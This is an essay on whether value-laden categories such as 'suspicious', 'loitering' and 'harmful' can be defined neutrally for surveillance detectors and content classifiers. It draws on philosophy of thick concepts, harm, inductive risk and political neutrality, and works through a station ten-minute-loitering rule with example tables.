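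## Whether a value-laden category can be defined neutrally

Suppose a station operator replaces the word "suspicious" in its policy with "a person stationary for ten minutes". The operator might call the new category neutral, and could mean any of three things. The wording is neutral if people can apply it without approving or disapproving of anyone. The reasons for the rule are neutral if they don't depend on values that some of the people subject to it reject. The effects are neutral if the rule burdens different groups about equally.

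The ten-minute rule is worded neutrally, but nobody can tell from the text whether the reasons for it are neutral. TfL timed people to find those at risk of suicide, while Axis recommends much the same measurement for preventing vandalism. The rule's effects are probably uneven, because people with nowhere else to go tend to stay in stations longer than commuters do. Most philosophical arguments for and against neutral definitions bear on only one kind of neutrality, whether of wording, reasons or effects.

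### Replacing the word with a measurement

A designer can replace the disputed word with a list of things people can observe. Two annotators who disagree about whether guards should move homeless people out of a ticket hall can still agree that a man stood there for ten minutes. The man can also check the alert against the recording. A rule written this way also avoids the vagueness for which American courts struck down loitering laws.

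Critics reply that the choice of what to measure isn't neutral, even if the wording is. Somebody chose to time people who stand still, to ignore people who push past others on the stairs, and to set the threshold at ten minutes rather than thirty. Watching the station for longer wouldn't show whether those choices were right. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, separates two debates: whether the written definition captures what people care about, and whether the labels match that definition. Labels could match the ten-minute rule very well even if nobody had debated whether the rule captures what people care about. Skipping that first debate seems to be common. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review in which more than half of the AI benchmarks examined relied on a contested definition or had none.

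A language model can now draft many plausible definitions of one concept, each with a slightly different boundary, but *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) points out that it can't determine which of them answers the research question. Writing more definitions therefore doesn't solve the problem of defining a value-laden category neutrally.

Philippa Foot thought that a description can sometimes establish a judgment by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, she argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect can't consistently deny that it is rude, and to call it rude is to condemn it. A similar argument about the station would go:

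- He stood still for ten minutes.
- So he was loitering.
- So he did something that was bad in at least one way.

A common reply, modelled on one by R. M. Hare, is that the same reasoning gives absurd results when someone rejects the values a word carries. A person can accept that a dance is an overt sexual display, which is roughly what "lewd" describes, and see nothing wrong with it. Likewise, anyone can accept that the man stood still for ten minutes without thinking he did anything bad. The disapproval must have another source, which in a detector can be the word on the guard's screen. An alert that reads "loitering" suggests that the man did something wrong, while one that reads "stationary, 10 minutes" leaves the guard to decide.

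The name of the category matters to annotators too. People who reject the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" are reluctant to say even that someone *isn't* chaste, because saying so still seems to convey approval of chastity. An annotator who thinks that standing around is nobody's business could have the same trouble with a form that offers only "loitering" and "not loitering". That annotator and the station manager could both answer the question "Was this person stationary for ten minutes?"

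### Why a description may never match the concept

"Disorderly", "suspicious" and arguably "harmful" are what the philosopher Bernard Williams called thick concepts. Thick concepts both evaluate and describe, whereas thin ones such as "bad" evaluate with little description. "Selfish" is thick because a bad act is selfish only if the person put their own interests first. Williams thought that whether a thick concept applies depends on the facts, and that when it does, it often gives someone a reason to act. An officer who calls a man's behaviour suspicious describes it and also implies that somebody should look into it.

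Many philosophers think a 1981 argument by John McDowell shows that no neutral description can replace a value-laden concept such as "cruel". Suppose someone could split "cruel" into disapproval and a neutral description that fits all and only cruel acts. An outsider who understood the description, but not why anyone disapproved, could then learn to recognise cruel acts, including new ones. McDowell thought no outsider could do this. If he was right, nobody can split the concept this way.

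Some philosophers claim that evaluative words are shapeless, meaning that the things such a word covers share no pattern that anyone could specify without making evaluations. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes examples that others have given in support. Margaret Little observes that people can be cruel by hurting a dog, making fun of someone who is easily upset or leaving a person off a guest list, while the pain of a spinal tap isn't cruel, and that nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin adds that one more fact can reverse the judgment. Refusing chocolate to a child who badly wants it might be cruel, but it can be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth, and sharing it might be kinder still if someone has just hurt her feelings. If "suspicious" is shapeless, the ten-minute rule and any longer list of observable behaviour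 are poor substitutes for it.

Separabilists, who think that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept are distinct, can reasonably reply that the descriptive part doesn't have to pick out the right cases by itself. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that "distributively just" means roughly that a distribution is good and has certain features, which the word leaves unspecified, that make any distribution that has them good. The two parts are separate, but nobody can identify the just distributions without knowing which features make a distribution good. By analogy, behaviour is suspicious if it has certain unspecified features that justify checking on the person.

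Both sides have much the same implication for someone writing a detector's policy, which is that a list of behaviours won't match "suspicious" until the writer has made a value judgment about which ones justify a check. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) says that explaining thick concepts to a machine seems to require separating their descriptive and evaluative parts. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, a programmer who separated them would still have nothing to compute, because the descriptive part leaves out the features that matter. *Making Intelligence* (2022), which discusses IQ tests and AI benchmarks, treats intelligence as a thick concept and argues that values affect how researchers define the measure itself, not only which projects they pursue.

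Separating the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick word such as "suspicious" makes some disputes clearer. An engineer can agree that a boy is wearing a hood but deny that a hood justifies a check. Inseparabilists, who hold that the two parts are fused, may be able to make the same criticism, since they can accept that a thick word implies some general description.

Väyrynen doubts that this difficulty is special to value-laden words. Nobody has defined "horse" or "red" in other terms that fit every case, and nobody can say what all painful things have in common without using the idea of pain, although "painful" isn't an evaluative word. If so, the failure to find a checklist for "cruel" is little evidence that values are the obstacle. This seems right. Engineers routinely train classifiers to recognise horses without a definition, because people agree about which animals are horses.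 "Suspicious" is a difficult target mainly because people disagree about which behaviour counts.

### If a classifier learns the pattern anyway

A classifier is a fairly good stand-in for McDowell's outsider, since it receives only pixels or text and need not care about cruelty. If it could label new cases as well as people who use the concept, it would presumably have found a pattern that doesn't exist according to the shapelessness thesis. Even a pattern too complicated for anyone to put into words would count against the thesis, because philosophers intend it as a claim about what is possible in principle.

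Existing detectors don't settle the question. Engineers usually test them on items much like the training data, whereas McDowell's outsider has to classify new kinds of cases. A language model isn't much of an outsider either, because it learned from text in which people constantly evaluate one another. A classifier can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes a hypothetical network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. It might rely on shape, on shoelaces, on a fabric texture that people would ignore, or on backgrounds that happen to differ between the two in that dataset. Any of these could produce a good test score, but a network that relied on backgrounds would fail on photographs taken elsewhere.

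Even a classifier that passed every test would have learned only how its annotators use the term. Väyrynen distinguishes the cases to which a term correctly applies from those to which its users think it applies, and labels record only what users think. A model that perfectly predicted which Chicago neighbourhoods residents found disorderly would probably have to respond to the race of the people living there, or to something correlated with it, as the residents did. Its operator could define the category as a list of network weights, without evaluative words, and would still be enforcing the residents' values.

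### Disputes that better evidence won't end

People who argue about a word usually agree on how to use it. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) gives the example of a dispute over whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera, where both sides know what would settle the question. Gallie thought that people lack this agreement about an important group of concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, and go on disputing their proper use with real arguments on each side.

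Gallie's best-known illustration is a sports championship with no agreed way of deciding who won. Bowker (2026) retells it in *When I say essentially contested concept*. Each group of fans insists that its own team plays the game as it should be played, and they argue with evidence and passion but rarely agree. Bowker sees the same thing in medical education committees that debate "competence" and "professionalism". In Gallie's view, such a dispute is part of the concept, and a sharper definition won't end it.

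It isn't clear that the words used for detectors are essentially contested in Gallie's sense. If "harmful" is, no definition of it can rest on reasons that everyone accepts, however descriptive the wording. But two of Gallie's seven conditions are that the concept credits someone with a valued achievement and that its rival users look back to a shared example, as different churches look back to the early Christians. Calling behaviour suspicious doesn't credit anyone with an achievement, and there is no model case of suspicious behaviour that all sides admire.

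Critics have also objected that a long dispute doesn't prove that the concept is responsible for it. The people arguing may have different interests, one side may be wrong, or they may be using one word for two ideas. A common answer to this last worry is to separate a concept from its conceptions, the more specific interpretations people give it. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) uses this distinction to examine how someone could justify one metric over another, and gives retributive and social justice as two conceptions of justice. The station manager and a homelessness charity might share the concept of misusing a public space but have different conceptions of it.

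Gallie's argument is therefore a good warning against expecting a better definition or more data to produce agreement about reasons. Some definitions can still be better than others. A platform can choose a conception for a particular purpose and defend it, and its users can point out that the conception fails even for that purpose.

### What it means to harm someone

Philosophers disagree about harm even in the abstract. In his 1980s work on the limits of criminal law, Joel Feinberg argued that the law should treat harm as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged him.

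The counterfactual comparative account leaves out the wrong. In the version that Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends, an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. If W is how well the person's life goes,

event e harms S if W(S without e) > W(S with e)

The table applies the two accounts, somewhat roughly, to posts that a moderator might see.

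| Post | A setback that wrongs someone | Worse off than otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A truthful review that costs a restaurant customers | Not harmful, since the reviewer wrongs nobody | Harmful to the owner |
| A video that an adult makes of himself doing a stunt in which he breaks his arm | Not harmful to him, since he consented | Harmful to him, if filming led him to do it |
| A woman's home address, posted a minute before someone else would have posted it | Harmful, since it violates her privacy | Not harmful overall |

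The last row is an example of preemption, one of two standard problems for the counterfactual account. Without the first post, the second would have left the woman just as badly off, so the account implies that the first did her no overall harm. The other problem concerns omissions. If a man plans to give a friend £50 and then keeps the money, the friend is worse off than he would have been, so the account seems to imply that the man has harmed him.

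Ben Bradley thinks the counterfactual account is the most plausible one available but that these two problems are fatal to it. In 2012 he recommended that moral theorists stop using the notion of harm. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) answers five objections to the account, and Hanna tries to solve Bradley's two problems, although a reply also titled *Harm* argues that he fails. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* proposes replacing the account with one on which, roughly, an event harms people by having a negative influence on their well-being.

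Platforms have in effect followed Bradley's advice. Their detailed rules mostly cover specific things such as threats, slurs and home addresses, rather than harm in general. Reviewers can therefore work without a theory of harm, but whoever writes the list still needs some reason to include home addresses and leave out bad restaurant reviews. Feinberg's account explains the difference better than the counterfactual account does, but it relies on a view of people's rights, and a reader who rejects that view has no reason to accept the list as neutral. The counterfactual account relies instead on a view of what makes a life go better or worse.

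These accounts also affect how an operator should think about false alarms. A person who stands still for ten minutes harms nobody on either account. If a guard stops and embarrasses her, she is worse off than she would have been, so the guard has harmed her on the counterfactual account. On Feinberg's account, whether the guard has harmed her depends on whether the guard had a right to stop her.

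### The cost of a mistake

Even a category with entirely factual wording requires value judgments if people can make mistakes in applying it. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists who accept or reject one must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

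Philosophers now call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. It arises under the ten-minute rule when someone walks between the camera and the person standing still, and the software loses track of that person for three seconds. An engineer has to decide whether the clock should then restart. Restarting it means the system will miss some long stays, while letting it run means the system will sometimes add one person's stay to another's. The engineer can't tell from the definition "stationary for ten minutes" which mistake is worse.

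The purpose of an alert helps determine which errors are acceptable. *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes a 2007 passage in which Heather Douglas observes that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts try to avoid convicting innocent people and accept that some guilty ones go free. A station that sends staff to ask whether someone is all right resembles the emergency room. A station that sends the police is closer to the court and shouldn't use the same detector settings.

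Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A vet might reasonably use it on a pet monkey even if a doctor wouldn't give it to a child. A scientist who declared the vaccine safe couldn't serve both well, so the scientist should report the probability and let each decide.

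Most detectors produce a score before anyone applies a threshold, so they can report the score without deciding what to do about it. Some developers have tried to teach language models to do the same. In an exercise from *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), a model reads about a student who has passed none of nine courses and must say whether the university should step in to prevent a dropout. The exercise gives the cost of missing a dropout but not the cost of stepping in needlessly, so the correct answer is to report a probability, point out the missing cost and make no decision.

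Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and so has judged the evidence for it to be good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He conceded that this was among the most serious difficulties for his view, and that they might be fatal to it, but he thought they couldn't rescue Rudner's. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results. A guard is in a similar position to those governments, because someone has to decide whether a score of 0.34 triggers an alert.

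Douglas (2000) makes the most damaging objection to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Scientists already risk mistakes when they collect and classify their data, before anyone calculates a probability, and the people who later act on the results never see those choices. Her main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study that tested whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The paper industry paid for the 1990 review, in which seven pathologists settled their disagreements about the slides by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards. Calling every borderline slide harmless risks leaving the public unprotected, while calling them all cancerous risks imposing needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would have helped,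 but the higher doses visibly damaged the liver.

Annotators play the same role for a detector as the pathologists. If they tend to label borderline clips as loitering, the detector's scores will reflect their view of which mistake is worse, and a client can't remove that view by choosing a different threshold. Jeffrey could answer that annotators should report probabilities too. That would work for whether a tumour is present or whether someone stayed for ten minutes, because the annotators would be unsure about a fact. It makes less sense for "suspicious" when two annotators know everything that happened and disagree about whether it matters.

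The argument from error therefore rules out neutral reasons, even for a category with neutral wording. It also applies to claims about how well a detector works. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) considers the claim that people's life outcomes are hard to predict, and notes that an error in either direction would cause social harms that someone has to weigh.

### Stating the values

Rudner concluded that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova has developed a similar idea for research on well-being. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, she calls an empirical generalisation a mixed claim if the definition of one of its terms relies on a standard of what is good. "Unemployment lowers well-being" and "Loitering fell by a fifth after the station installed brighter lights" are both examples. In LSE's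 *Value-Added Science*, she explains that this reliance on values differs from inductive risk, because a researcher with perfect evidence would still need to decide what well-being is.

Some researchers would prefer to leave the definition to others and just look for correlations. Alexandrova answers in *Can the science of well-being be value free?* that they would still have to choose which of people's judgments about their own lives to measure. Researchers can also make the claim conditional, as in "if loitering means standing still for ten minutes, then loitering fell by a fifth." Philosophers disagree about whether this loses anything. A council that paid for lights at a station probably does lose something, because it wanted to know whether the station had improved.

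Alexandrova proposes keeping mixed claims and regulating them. She argues that researchers should disclose the values in their measures, find out whether anyone disputes them, and consult the people concerned. A station could publish the ten-minute limit and the reason for it, such as reaching people at risk of suicide, and invite passengers and homelessness charities to object.

This would give people much of what they want from neutrality, because they could find the value judgment and argue with it, though the category still wouldn't be neutral in its reasons or effects. People can't do that with Cisco's definitions of harassment, which are unpublished, however consistently models apply them. The proposal's weakness is that people may still disagree after everyone has been heard, and the station has to set a limit anyway.

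### Fair procedures and uneven effects

John Rawls looked for neutrality in how a society justifies its rules. In one sense of neutrality he discussed, the state must not do anything "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", meaning a person's overall view of what is right and good. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, quote this definition and argue that the underlying ideas also apply to private AI developers. Rawls's related idea of public reason is that people should defend basic political rules with reasons that citizens of different outlooks could reasonably accept. Flagging someone who stands in one place for ten minutes comes close to meeting that standard if the reason is that the person may need help, but not if the reason is that idle people lower the tone of the place.

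A fair procedure can help when people accept different reasons, and the public drafting exercises attempted one. But somebody first has to choose the participants and the voting rule. Fisher and colleagues add that neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance, and that doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. A station without a written rule isn't neutral either, because whoever is watching the screens decides what counts as suspicious.

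Rawls didn't claim that fair rules would have even effects. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he thought neutrality of effect was impossible, since a society's institutions inevitably influence which ways of life flourish. Joseph Raz agreed that any serious political morality has this influence. He also criticised Rawls for trying to justify principles of justice without claiming that they are true, and argued that nobody can recommend a theory of justice without recommending it as true. But Raz thought that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues build on this by proposing ways to approximate it. One of them, uniform neutrality, requires a system M to respond to an input x in about the same way whatever it knows about the user:

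M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where K and L are two sets of information about users. The ten-minute rule satisfies a version of this, because it treats everyone who stands still alike.

Its effects can still be very uneven. Suppose 10,000 commuters and 50 people with nowhere else to go use the station in a day, and every alert is correct.

| Limit | Commuters flagged | People with nowhere else to go flagged | Second group's share of alerts |
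|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 100 | 40 | 29% |
| Thirty minutes | 5 | 30 | 86% |

The longer limit disturbs fewer people in both groups, but a much larger share of its alerts are for people with nowhere else to go. An operator should prefer thirty minutes if the priority is to reduce the number of homeless people a guard approaches, or ten if it is balance between the groups. To flag both groups at the same rate, the system would have to identify homeless people and apply a different limit to them, so it would no longer treat everyone uniformly.
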